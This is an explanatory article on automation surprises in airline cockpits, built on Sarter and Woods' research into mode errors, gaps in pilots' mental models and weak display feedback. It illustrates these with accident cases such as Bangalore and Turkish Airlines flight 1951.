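# When automation surprises are most likely: machines that act on their own, gaps in users' mental models, and weak feedback

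## What is an automation surprise, and what are the three conditions?

An automation surprise happens when a user discovers that an automated system has done something they didn't expect, or failed to do something they did. The idea comes from research on airline pilots in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers took over much of the moment-to-moment work of flying. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits.

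One incident that Sarter and Woods (1993) collected from Boeing 737-300 pilots, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, shows the pattern. A crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. Nobody changed the cruise altitude stored in the aircraft's computer. Later, the aircraft reached the point where the display showed its descent should begin, but it did not descend. By the time the pilots traced the problem to the old altitude entry, they had passed the descent point and the speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. The steep descent set off an alert at air traffic control, and the speed climbed to the maximum limit.

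### Modes and mental models

Three linked systems controlled that aircraft. The autopilot steers, the autothrottle sets engine thrust, and the flight management system holds the planned route and guides the aircraft along it. Pilots use a keypad to enter the route, with its altitudes and speeds, into the flight management system. For a quick change, they can instead use a separate panel to dial in a single target, such as a new heading, and choose the setting that will make the aircraft reach it. A target on the panel produces one manoeuvre, while a route in the flight management system produces a long series of them with no further input from the crew.

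Each of these settings is a mode, which determines how a system behaves and how it interprets the user's inputs. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares cockpit modes to those of a universal remote control. If the remote is in television mode, someone who presses the power button to start the DVD player turns off the television instead. On one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots use the same display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent, and the active mode determines which one the aircraft flies. On that display, 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

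A pilot who confuses two modes makes a mode error. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define this as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode while the device is in another. Psychologists first studied such errors with word processors and other devices that did nothing until the user pressed a key. A user who remembers the last setting of such a device knows its current one.

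Cockpit automation removed that assurance. It can change modes because the aircraft has reached a target altitude or because the speed is about to leave its safe range. This is called an indirect mode change, which the system makes without a command immediately before it. Pilots then need more than a memory of their last command. They need what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, which means knowing which modes are active, what those modes will make the system do, and which changes are coming. The cockpit's main aid is the mode annunciation, a short text on a display that names the active and armed modes (an armed mode takes over when some condition is met). Indirect mode changes also make errors of omission possible, in which a pilot misses a change and fails to step in.

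Mode awareness concerns what the system is doing now, while a mental model is the user's more lasting understanding of how it behaves in different situations. A user can have one without the other. The 737 crew may have known that the stored cruise altitude affects the start of the descent but forgotten to change it. In that case, their mental model was sound, but their understanding of the current situation was wrong. Another crew might track every annunciation and still not know what one of the modes does when air traffic control interrupts a descent.

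### From trigger to discovery

An automation surprise comes late in a sequence of events that Woods and Sarter trace back to a trigger. The trigger may be a slip by the crew, such as a mode error, or an indirect mode change caused by the system's internal logic or sensor readings. In the 737 case, it was an entry that nobody updated. From then on, the crew's beliefs about what the automation is doing and will do are wrong.

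Crews generally notice this gap when the aircraft does something odd, rather than from the displays that report on the automation. For example, the aircraft may pass the descent point without descending or fly through an altitude where it should have levelled off. The crew can begin to recover only after noticing this, in the time that remains.

The gap can stay open for a long time because it often has no visible effect. The 737 flew level at 29,000 feet with 31,000 in its computer, just as it would have with the right number, so the crew had no reason to suspect a problem until the descent was due. How much the mismatch matters depends on where the aircraft is when the crew discovers it. At cruise altitude, the 737 crew had room to sort things out, though the process was messy. According to Sarter and Woods, the crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990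 discovered an unintended mode only 10 seconds before impact, with the engines at idle.

The number of surprises can therefore differ from the number of gaps, because a crew that reprogrammes the computer for an unrelated reason may close a gap without ever learning that it existed.

### How the idea took shape

The research started from questions pilots were asking. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. (A glass cockpit has electronic screens in place of most of the dials.) The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener summed up what he had heard in the three questions he thought were most common in such cockpits: "What is it doing?",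 "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

Wiener had also asked Boeing 757 pilots whether the automation still did things that surprised them, and whether it still had modes and features they did not understand. More than half agreed with the first statement and about a fifth with the second, even after a year on the aircraft. These ratings did not show what the surprises were, so Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then both at Ohio State University, put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe actual surprises in detail. Of 887 pilots, 135 (15 per cent) replied. Pilots who had a surprise to describe were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how often surprises happen, but it is a reasonable way to find out what kinds there are. Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300, and later tested twenty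 pilots in a simulator.

This work already contains the elements of the later claim, but does not yet list them as three conditions. Sarter and Woods report that pilots were surprised by "uncommanded" mode changes, and they name weak display feedback and incomplete or wrong mental models as two factors behind many of the difficulties. Their draft paper on mode error in the same 1993 volume, later published as *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, again gives two sources of trouble, faulty mental models and opaque displays. In the draft, they present the machine's ability to change modes by itself as the reason pilots need mode awareness, rather than as a third source of trouble.

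The phrase "automation surprises" was also in use by then, and it became the title of a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). Charles Billings had set out a philosophy of human-centred aircraft automation for NASA in 1991. In 1998, Woods and Sarter delivered their final report to NASA on the whole programme. That report, republished as a book chapter in 2000, adds the machine's independence as a factor on an equal footing with the other two.

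### The three conditions

According to Woods and Sarter, the potential for automation surprises is "greatest when three factors converge". The factors are these:

1. The automated system acts on its own, without "immediately preceding directions" from the person who works with it.
2. The user's mental model has gaps, so that the user does not fully understand how the system behaves in "different situations".
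3. The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next, measured against what is actually happening in the world.

The words "immediately preceding" in the first condition mean that it covers a machine following instructions from an hour ago. Nobody has just told the machine to do what it does next, so nobody is primed to watch for it. The words "different situations" in the second condition allow for pilots who understand the system well on an ordinary flight but poorly on an unusual one.

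The third condition, weak feedback, can occur even when the information is on the screen. Woods and Sarter distinguish data availability, which only means that the data are displayed somewhere, from observability, which is how easily a user can tell from the data what the system is doing and will do. For example, a cockpit display may correctly show the active mode, but the pilot may still have to work out whether that mode will bring the aircraft down in time.

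Woods and Sarter claim that surprises are most likely when all three conditions are present, not that a surprise requires all three or must follow from them. Their account of triggers includes mode errors, which a pilot can make on a machine that has done nothing by itself, so a surprise doesn't require all three conditions. Elsewhere in the same report, they offer a shorter formula, without mental models, in which surprises result when a machine gains autonomy (the extent to which it starts and continues actions without new instructions) and authority (its power over the process it controls) without also becoming more observable.

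The 737 case fits the three conditions imperfectly. The feedback was evidently weak, since two pilots missed a 2,000-foot mismatch between the stored cruise altitude and the real one. It is impossible to tell from the report whether there was a gap in anyone's mental model. The first condition, that the machine acts on its own, fits only loosely, because the crew were relying on the computer to start the descent from an earlier instruction but were surprised when it did nothing.

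Woods and Sarter write that the evidence for the claim is strong. They combine surveys, training observations, simulator studies and incident reports, in which the same few factors kept turning up. This is good evidence that the factors matter, but much weaker evidence that the risk of surprise is greatest when all three conditions are present. The report does not compare flights with two of the conditions to flights with all three, or quantify how much each condition adds to the risk.

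### Human error, machine failure, or neither

After an accident that began with a surprise, people tend to conclude either that the pilots erred or that there is too much automation. Woods and Sarter illustrate both explanations with remarks from a 1997 talk by La Burthe of Airbus, who held that "clear misuse of automation" had contributed to crashes of "trouble free aircraft" and objected to specialists who spoke against automation as such.

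Woods and Sarter think both explanations wrongly treat the people and the technology as separate components, one of which must have failed. Mode error is their clearest counterexample, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. They call such events breakdowns in coordination between the crew and the automation, and they count automation surprises as one kind. In the 737 case, someone did forget to change a number, but the computer also kept a cruise altitude that the aircraft was not flying at, and the crew found out only when the descent failed to start. Calling the event pilot error is accurate but leaves out the machine's part in it, which a designer could change.

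This does not shift the blame to designers, which Woods and Sarter say would be no progress. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable about this. An operator types the number for one cue when the screen shows another, and the machine blows up. People blame the operator. More enlightened people then blame the managers and designers, who reply that they followed their profession's rules and had deadlines and budgets to meet, which also seems partly true.

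The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came to a similar view. After a crash at Nagoya in Japan and other accidents and incidents, it launched a study of how crews interact with cockpit automation. The study team published its findings in 1996, concluding that the problems were "not just isolated human or machine errors", as quoted by David Learmount in FlightGlobal. Woods and Sarter were both on the team, so its agreement with them is not fully independent support.

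Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes a literature still divided between two approaches. One judges the individual's thinking against a norm. The other examines how people and technology make sense of a situation together, and Woods and Sarter are much closer to this one. The best-known rival to their explanation is complacency, the idea that pilots trust the automation too much and check it too little, which fits better with the first approach.

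The three conditions make the coordination view specific enough to test. Before anything goes wrong, an investigator can check whether a system changes modes without a command, ask pilots what they expect it to do in an unusual situation, and test whether they notice a change on the display. Without the conditions, one could fairly object that the view predicts nothing, because almost any mishap involving a person and a machine can be described as a failure to coordinate.

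## How do automated systems come to act without a new instruction?

Airline crews want automation that acts without a new command each time. Sarter and Woods note that pilots can programme the flight management system to control the aircraft from takeoff through landing, so for much of every flight the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction. How easily the crew can anticipate its next action depends largely on what triggers that action.

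Sarter and Woods describe the few modes of early cockpit automation as a passive background. The pilot chose a mode and entered a target, and the system changed only when the pilot did something else, so pilots had little to predict. Each function had one overall setting, which could be shown in a single place on the display. Effects followed inputs quickly, and pilots seemed to catch their mistakes quickly too. Later systems offered several modes for the same function, spread the indications over several displays and lengthened the delay between an input and its result. They also began to make indirect mode changes.

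*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists mode changes that the user did not explicitly command among the design flaws that can lead to mode confusion. It takes the list from Nancy Leveson and colleagues. A system can also act without a new instruction while staying in the same mode. For example, an airliner that turns at a point on its stored route stays in the same navigation mode throughout the turn.

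### What sets off an uninstructed action

The most routine trigger is a target that the crew set earlier. As a climbing aircraft nears the altitude the pilot selected, the autopilot switches to a mode that levels the aircraft off gradually, and then to one that holds the altitude. Both changes happen without a new command on practically every flight, but they rarely surprise anyone because the pilot chose the altitude and can see the aircraft approaching it.

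A mode change triggered by a protection limit, such as the lowest safe speed, is harder to anticipate than one triggered by reaching a target, because the pilot chooses neither the limit nor when the change happens. It may also undo something the pilot has just asked for, which a mode change at a target does not.

Earlier inputs can also take effect late. The Boeing 737 crew who forgot to update their cruise altitude had this problem when the descent failed to start. A selected altitude is also an earlier input, so this trigger overlaps with preset targets. The practical difference is whether anyone still has the entry in mind. A pilot who has selected 29,000 feet is waiting for the aircraft to level off there, while a wrong number typed in before departure can sit unnoticed in the computer for hours.

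The system may also respond to a change in its surroundings. It detects such changes through its sensors, so a false reading can set off the same response as a true one. On an instrument approach, one radio beam guides the aircraft left and right, and another, the glide slope, guides it down towards the runway. The pilot arms the approach mode in advance, and the mode takes over when the receivers pick up the beams. If the glide slope signal then fails, the automation's behaviour changes again.

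Finally, one subsystem can trigger another. When the autopilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows, and the autothrottle adds thrust to restore the speed. The pilot didn't ask for the loss of speed or the extra thrust.

Sarter and Woods also point out that a change can come from the other pilot rather than from the machine acting on its own. Either pilot can operate the automation without the other's consent, so the captain may not know about a mode that the first officer has selected. Sarter and Woods think this is most troublesome when two experienced operators have developed different ways of using the system, since the effect of one operator's input may depend on what the other did before.

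### A climb that changes mode

The vertical-speed mode of the Boeing 737-300 shows how a protection limit works. The pilot dials in a rate of climb. The autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold that rate, and the autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the selected airspeed. This works as long as the engines have spare thrust.

Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 250 knots and the pilot dials in 3,000 feet per minute. (The numbers here are illustrative.) The rate of climb that an aircraft can sustain at a steady speed is

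climb rate = airspeed × (thrust − drag) / weight.

Suppose that full climb thrust can sustain only 2,000 feet per minute without a loss of speed. The autopilot still holds the nose high enough to climb at 3,000. The autothrottle reaches its limit, so the aircraft loses speed to maintain the extra climb. At first it loses about three-quarters of a knot each second, and the loss quickens because a slower aircraft has to point more steeply upwards to keep the same rate of climb. After about 25 seconds it is 20 knots slower. If this continued, the aircraft would stall, meaning its wings would no longer produce enough lift to support it.

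Before that happens, the system abandons vertical-speed mode and changes to another, called level change. The autopilot and the autothrottle now do different jobs:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode | Vertical speed | Level change |
| What the autopilot holds with the nose | The selected climb rate | Airspeed |
| What the autothrottle does | Adjusts thrust to hold airspeed | Holds climb thrust |
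| Resulting climb rate | 3,000 feet per minute | Whatever the available thrust allows |
| What put the mode in place | The pilot's selection | Low airspeed |

The pilot commanded vertical-speed mode and a climb of 3,000 feet per minute. That rate caused the switch to level change, the lower nose and the slower climb, none of which the pilot had commanded. A lower rate would not have changed the mode. Pilots who call such a change "uncommanded" are right that they did not select the new mode, but the term leaves out that the value they entered caused it.

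Giving up the climb rate is much better than stalling, so the protection has worked as intended. But it can cause problems if the pilot still expects to climb at 3,000 feet per minute. For instance, if air traffic control has asked the crew to pass a certain altitude by a certain point, the aircraft will now reach that altitude too late. The delay of about half a minute between the input and the mode change makes this mistaken expectation more likely, because the pilot has time to confirm that the climb has started and turn to something else.

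### When an input does more than the pilot asked

The Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the selected speed by lowering the nose. The automation ignores any altitude limits stored in the route while this mode is active. Sarter and Woods list at least three ways to activate it:

- The pilot selects a lower altitude and then pulls the altitude knob.
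- The pilot pulls the speed knob while the aircraft is in another mode, called expedite.
- The pilot selects a lower altitude while the aircraft is already levelling off at the previous one.

Only the first resembles a request for an open descent. Sarter and Woods attribute the Bangalore activation to the last. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of its earlier target altitude and was levelling off, a phase in which dialling in a lower altitude also changed the mode. They infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the old target and so had no reason to expect or watch for a mode change. That inference is plausible, but it rests on what the aircraft did rather than on a report from the pilot.

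The case only partly fits "without immediately preceding directions", because the pilot had given a direction seconds earlier, though it was about altitude. The pilot did not explicitly command the mode change, so by that test it was indirect. This seems the more useful way to classify it, because a pilot who has unknowingly changed the mode has no more reason to check it than one who has touched nothing.

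### How a fault in one subsystem spreads to others

In the climb example, the autopilot and the autothrottle affect each other through the aircraft itself, because the angle of the nose changes the speed. Engineers call this coupling, which means that a change or fault in one subsystem alters the behaviour of another. Subsystems can also be coupled through a shared sensor or a data connection, which is harder for a pilot to see.

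Both kinds contributed to the loss of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 that crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol on 25 February 2009. Five passengers and four crew members died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) traced the sequence of events to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off it. During the approach, the left altimeter showed −8 feet while the aircraft was still far above the ground.

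The autothrottle took its height from that altimeter. Just before touchdown it normally enters a mode called "retard flare", which reduces the engines to idle so that the aircraft settles onto the runway. Because the altimeter read −8 feet, the autothrottle did this in mid-approach.

Meanwhile, the autopilot continued the approach. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that the crew were using the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the working right altimeter. It kept the aircraft on the glide slope, but with the engines at idle, it could do so only by steadily raising the nose as the speed fell. Each subsystem did what its designers intended for the height it received, but they received different heights.

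Idle thrust also looked right at first. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the runway, so it met the glide slope from above and had to descend and slow down at the same time, and a crew in that position expects the engines to be at idle. The fault became noticeable only when the aircraft had slowed to its approach speed and the thrust should have come back up.

According to Lacagnina (2010), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots did not heed the falling airspeed until the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of an approaching stall. Their responses were uncoordinated, and they applied full thrust too late to recover in the height they had left. The autothrottle made the recovery harder because it was still engaged when the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, and it moved them back to idle. The captain then had to disconnect it and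 push the levers forward again.

The faulty altimeter cannot be the whole explanation, because the same aircraft had flown with it before and landed safely. *Agent-Based Simulation of Flight TK1951 Crash Landing on Final Approach* (Jaberi, 2017) models the pilots and the aircraft's systems as interacting agents to explain why this flight crashed, and estimates how well the pilots perform as their tasks pile up. Adding the short line-up to the approach disrupted the pilots' work more than the faulty altimeter alone did, whether or not the altimeter was also faulty. In the last part of the approach, the short line-up reduced the simulated pilot to "opportunistic control", with much slower responses.

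Jaberi modelled an ordinary crew of two, whereas flight 1951 had a third pilot, and the results depend on assumptions about how workload affects people. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about what these pilots experienced, but it fits the Board's conclusion, quoted by Lacagnina, that the accident came from a "convergence of circumstances", including air traffic control.

### What eighteen other cases add

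One accident can't show whether this kind of interaction is common, so Rayo and colleagues (2025) looked for it in eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which they re-analysed in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*. Accident investigations often follow the crew's decisions through time, but their method, automation-centred process tracing, follows the automation. At each stage, they examined how its behaviour helped, hindered or contributed to what happened. They traced how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation arose and were resolved. Woods (2025) presents the results in *Risks Out-of-Control*.

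Several of the findings concern how automated systems affect one another. One system can hide another's misbehaviour or wrong configuration. It can also compensate for the misbehaviour and so put the aircraft into an unusual state from which it is even harder for the crew to recover. Both happened on the Schiphol approach. After the thrust had gone, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the glide slope, which made the aircraft's path look normal but brought it close to a stall near the ground.

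Rayo and colleagues found that connections between systems can spread an otherwise isolated failure, and that the links between the systems that supply information and those that control the aircraft may be direct or indirect. A complicated set of links can defeat a backup without anyone noticing. The 737-800 at Schiphol had two radio altimeters, but the second did not stop the autothrottle from acting on faulty readings from the first. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a single bad sensor also led an automated system to act on the flight controls.

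Automation designed to detect failures in other automation can also fail. When it misses a fault, the crew may take longer to diagnose the problem or may look in the wrong place. When it gives a false alert, they may take an unwarranted action. Rayo and colleagues also describe automated systems that counteract or overrule the crew's attempts to fix a deteriorating situation, much as the autothrottle did with the thrust levers.

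Woods reports that the crews played a central part in resolving the automation's misbehaviour, mainly by switching some systems off or changing which system controlled what. This was often hard to do in time because the division of authority could be ambiguous, and changes to it could be hidden or poorly communicated. Control could also pass back to the crew late and all at once.

Woods doesn't say how many of the eighteen cases support each finding. All the cases were abnormal, so they leave out flights on which one system compensated for another and nobody needed to know. They are good evidence that these interactions happen and of the forms they take, but they can't show how often coupling does harm or whether it does more harm than good.

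Woods and Sarter's 1998 wording describes one automated system and one person who has not just instructed it, but in a modern cockpit another machine may trigger the action, using a reading from a third. Woods connects this to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which do the right thing for the situation represented inside them even when the real one is different. Cutting the thrust is right for an aircraft about to touch down. To foresee the autothrottle doing this at Schiphol, the pilots would have had to know both which altimeter fed it and what it does near the ground.

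### Why uninstructed changes are harder to track

A pilot who presses a button knows roughly what should happen and where to look for it, so checking the display is a natural last step. When the system changes by itself, the pilot has done nothing that would prompt a check.

Pilots could in principle solve this by watching the mode annunciations all the time, but Sarter and Woods say they do not need to during the long stretches when the aircraft's behaviour changes slowly. They need instead to predict when a change is due and look then. When pilots command a change, they know when to expect it. When a change is uninstructed, they have to work out its timing from the rule that governs it and the current state of whatever the rule depends on. To know when to look at Bangalore, a pilot had to know both that selecting a new altitude during levelling off also changes the mode and that the aircraft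 was within 200 feet of its old target.

This prediction is much easier for some triggers than for others. The altimeter gives the pilot a running cue by showing the aircraft approaching a selected altitude. A pilot can also anticipate reaching a speed limit, but only by watching the airspeed and remembering that the mode will change at the limit. If the trigger is an old entry in the flight management system, the cue may have come hours earlier. If it is a fault in another subsystem, the crew may have no cue that they could reasonably connect with what happens next.

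Even routine changes can be hard to predict. In their simulator study, Sarter and Woods found that only five of the twenty pilots knew when to expect the indication that go-around mode was available. Pilots use this mode to abandon a landing and climb away, and the indication appears by itself on a normal approach. This result does not show that the other fifteen would have missed the indication when it appeared. But a pilot who does not know when to expect a change can notice it only by happening to look at the right moment or by seeing its effect on the aircraft.

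The changes also tend to cluster when pilots are busiest. On final approach, many can occur within a short time while the crew are configuring the aircraft, talking to air traffic control and preparing to land. Rayo and colleagues found the same time pressure in their cases. They also found that when automation goes wrong, it can speed events up, leaving the crew less time to work out what it is doing.

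An action that should happen but doesn't is the hardest to catch. An unexpected mode change at least puts a new word on a display. At Schiphol, "retard flare" had been active since well before thrust was needed again, and the annunciation did not change when the engines should have sped up.

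## What do users fail to understand about the machine?

To predict what an automated system will do next, a pilot has to know the rules it follows. The most detailed evidence about what pilots know comes from the Boeing 737-300 simulator study by Sarter and Woods. They wanted to find gaps in pilots' knowledge that a survey would miss, because pilots can't report a misunderstanding they haven't yet discovered in flight.

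### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

Fourteen of the twenty airline pilots already flew the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft and had no glass-cockpit hours. All twenty flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a part-task trainer, a limited simulator built for teaching the flight management system. An instructor in the other seat played the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did and said.

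Sarter and Woods designed the flight around difficulties they had found in their survey and while watching pilots train. The probes were either events, such as a lost radio signal or an amended clearance, or questions, asked during quiet stretches, about what the aircraft would do in a given situation.

Routine work went well. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse when the situation was less usual or when they had to explain what the automation was doing:

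| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who knew it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| To disconnect the autothrottle when aborting a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| The two main autothrottle indications during the take-off roll | 5 |
| The height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave approach mode | 3 |
| How the aircraft holds its speed when the computer flies a fixed descent path | 9 |
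| How it holds its speed in the computer's other type of descent | 8 |

The aborted take-off is the most alarming of these. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the thrust and brake. But at 40 knots the autothrottle is still driving the levers towards take-off thrust. Unless the pilot disconnects it, the autothrottle will push the levers forward again once the pilot lets go. From 64 knots, it leaves them where the pilot puts them.

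The question about approach mode was how to leave it when the plane is already following the radio beams down to the runway and air traffic control orders a turn to avoid other traffic. The pilot can press the go-around buttons, retune the radio receiver, or switch off the autopilot and both flight directors (which show each pilot how to steer). Safety requires only one working method, so failing to name all three is less worrying than naming none, as seven pilots did. Another seven gave a method that works along with at least one that does not.

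Sarter and Woods also cut off the glide slope signal at about 3,000 feet. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that it had gone, although they were looking at the display from which its symbols had disappeared. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet per minute, an aircraft at that height is little more than four minutes from the ground. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays, and the slow detection may owe as much to the display as to the pilots' knowledge. When asked about the consequences, 54 per cent answered correctly, but only 15 per cent knew that they would be different below 1,500 feet. (These percentages fit a group of 13 rather than 20, so some pilots probably did not get the questions.)

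Experience helped pilots understand some of the automation's behavior. Nine of the fourteen experienced pilots knew that selecting too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode makes the system switch to level change mode, while none of the six trainees did. But Sarter and Woods found major differences between the two groups on only three tasks.

Twenty volunteers from one airline are too few to show how common any of these gaps was among pilots in general. The trainer also could not reproduce everything a pilot would see and feel, and the pilots described the aborted take-off rather than performing it. A pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them creep forward and disconnect the autothrottle, so the answers may overstate the danger. The questions may have had the opposite effect by drawing attention to things a pilot would overlook on an ordinary flight. The aircraft had the displays and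 mode logic of its time, so the figures can't be applied to a current airliner.

A later and larger study found a similar pattern. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew, and analysed 178 of the questionnaires. When an aircraft overshot the approach beam after a sharp turn, 83 per cent gave only acceptable explanations, compared with 21 per cent when an aircraft missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent. Mauro and colleagues think the overshoot was easier to explain because a pilot flying by hand would face the same problem, whereas the descent depends on calculations hidden inside the computer. The pilots did not have to fly the type of aircraft described, so some may have been guessing about an unfamiliar system.

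### Different kinds of gap

Some pilots did not know when go-around mode becomes available. Eight of the twenty in the simulator knew that it happens at a certain height but could not recall the height, which is 2,000 feet, and four had no idea.

Three others were wrongly sure that the mode becomes available when the aircraft captures the glide slope. Pilots were also wrong about how to leave approach mode. Six thought that pressing the approach button a second time would release it, and five expected to get out by selecting another vertical mode. (Sarter and Woods give the number of pilots who offered an ineffective method as seven in one place and fourteen in another, so the total is uncertain.) In an emergency, a false belief can be worse than not knowing, because the pilot spends time on an action that does nothing.

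Some pilots also wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan, according to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008).

A pilot may also know a fact and fail to use it. Three of the sixteen who left the autothrottle connected realised their omission as soon as someone asked about it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not apply when it is needed. These three pilots would have passed a written test, but one of the four who gave the right answer might have failed it, because that pilot thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

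Pilots may also be unaware of gaps in their mental models. One said after the simulated flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods call such pilots miscalibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match their knowledge. A pilot who is unaware of a gap has no reason to look up the answer or choose a more familiar mode.

The evidence for miscalibration is weaker than the evidence for the other gaps. Sarter and Woods infer it partly by comparing their simulator results with the earlier surveys, in which pilots reported fewer problems than the simulator revealed. But the surveys had different pilots respond to a general statement, and a pilot can sincerely deny being confused by the automation yet be unable to answer a question about aborting a takeoff at 40 knots.

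The pilots in Mauro and colleagues' study rated their knowledge of automation as moderate to large on average, and only eight called it small or very small. These ratings seem too high given their explanations of the missed altitude limits, although "moderate" is a modest claim. Pilots who found the flight management system more predictable also explained the events better, so their sense of how well they could predict the system had some basis.

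Wrong information can mislead a pilot whose mental model is sound, so a surprise alone does not show that the pilot had any of these gaps. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined 234 reports that US airline crews filed in 2012 about such surprises. Some of the pilots understood afterwards what had happened, but others still did not.

### Why the gaps last

One reason users misunderstand the machine is that they have so much to learn. The Boeing researchers counted about 25 modes on a typical airliner, and a NASA study described by Aviation Today found 289 rules for changes between vertical modes alone. Manuals do not always set out the rules clearly. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) tried to list every rule by which four of the 737's modes become armed, active or inactive. The operations manual was incomplete and in places wrong,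 so Javaux also needed the maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and sessions in a simulator. Javaux found 44 rules for the four modes.

A 737-300 pilot has at least five ways to change altitude but can get by with two or three on an ordinary day. Sarter and Woods found that pilots become proficient in a subset of the modes and stay proficient only in those. The modes they use can suit the situation well. When the experienced pilots had to follow a radio bearing soon after take-off, thirteen of the fourteen used the panel, which is quick and lets them keep their eyes up. At 29,000 feet, with more time, eleven of them programmed a descent into the computer. But pilots who rely on a subset don't see how the other modes behave. If the computer confuses them, they can go back to the panel and carry on without resolving the confusion.

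Situations that would expose a gap in a user's mental model are rare. Airliners seldom abort a take-off at 40 knots, so a pilot can have the wrong procedure in mind for years without consequence. If something odd happens, weak feedback may leave the pilot unable to tell what caused it.

Pilots learn much of what they know about the automation after training. The courses that Sarter and Woods observed taught recipes for particular tasks more than how the parts of the system fit together. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Bramble of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cited a 2012 study in which pilots estimated that they had learned about 42 per cent of what they knew about the automation from flying passengers rather than in the classroom. Sixty per cent did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding until they had been flying passengers for about three months.

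Users can feel comfortable with a system without understanding it. Hutchins (2012), in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, followed fifteen pilots who were moving to the Airbus A320, interviewing them during training and at intervals over their first eighteen months on the line. They first mastered the modes whose targets they set on the panel. After eighteen months, they still did not fully understand the managed descent, in which the computer works out a path that the aircraft can fly at idle thrust. Hutchins inferred this partly from which words the pilots used and how often they used them together, which is an indirect measure, and only seven pilots remained for the last interviews. Mauro and colleagues, with a much larger group, found no relation between flying experience and the quality of pilots' explanations, so experience alone evidently does not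 fill the gaps.

### How experience simplifies a mental model

Experience can even help create gaps in users' mental models. Javaux proposed that this happens because people remember the conditions that make a difference in their own experience. A condition that is nearly always met makes no difference, so it drops out of the model. Javaux calls this frequential simplification.

Take the 737's altitude hold mode, which keeps the aircraft level at its current altitude. In Javaux's description, the mode becomes active if

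the pilot presses the altitude hold button AND the glide slope mode is not active.

Pilots press this button several times on a normal flight, almost always away from the glide slope. Their experience fits a shorter rule equally well, that pressing the button turns on altitude hold. The two rules give different answers in only one of the four possible cases:

| Button pressed? | Glide slope mode active? | Full rule | Simplified rule |
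|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change | No change |
| No | Yes | No change | No change |
| Yes | No | Altitude hold | Altitude hold |
| Yes | Yes | No change | Altitude hold |

Suppose that one press in a thousand happens with the glide slope mode active. The chance that a pilot never meets the exception in 500 presses is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. For that pilot, the shorter rule has worked every time. When air traffic control later asks the crew to level off during the final approach, the pilot presses the button repeatedly with no result. Javaux reports seeing this happen. The shorter rule is also close to what the five pilots in the simulator study believed when they expected another vertical mode to release them from approach mode.

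Pilots may also forget a whole rule if it rarely applies. They use the altitude hold rule constantly and forget only its exception, but the switch from vertical speed to level change hardly ever happens in normal flying. Some of the experienced pilots in the simulator had apparently forgotten that rule entirely.

Pilots also fill gaps in their knowledge by analogy, which Javaux calls inferential simplification. In several climb modes, the autopilot levels the aircraft off as it nears the selected altitude, so pilots expect go-around mode to do the same. When both autopilots are flying the approach, go-around mode does this only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the tail surface that balances the aircraft is suitably set. Both conditions are usually met, but if either is not, the aircraft climbs past the selected altitude when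 the pilot expects it to level off.

The aborted take-off fits the same account. Javaux notes that pilots usually practise aborts near the highest speed at which they can still stop, because these are the most dangerous. At that speed, pulling the levers back also disconnects the autothrottle. Pilots therefore learn the procedure without learning that it depends on the aircraft having passed 64 knots.

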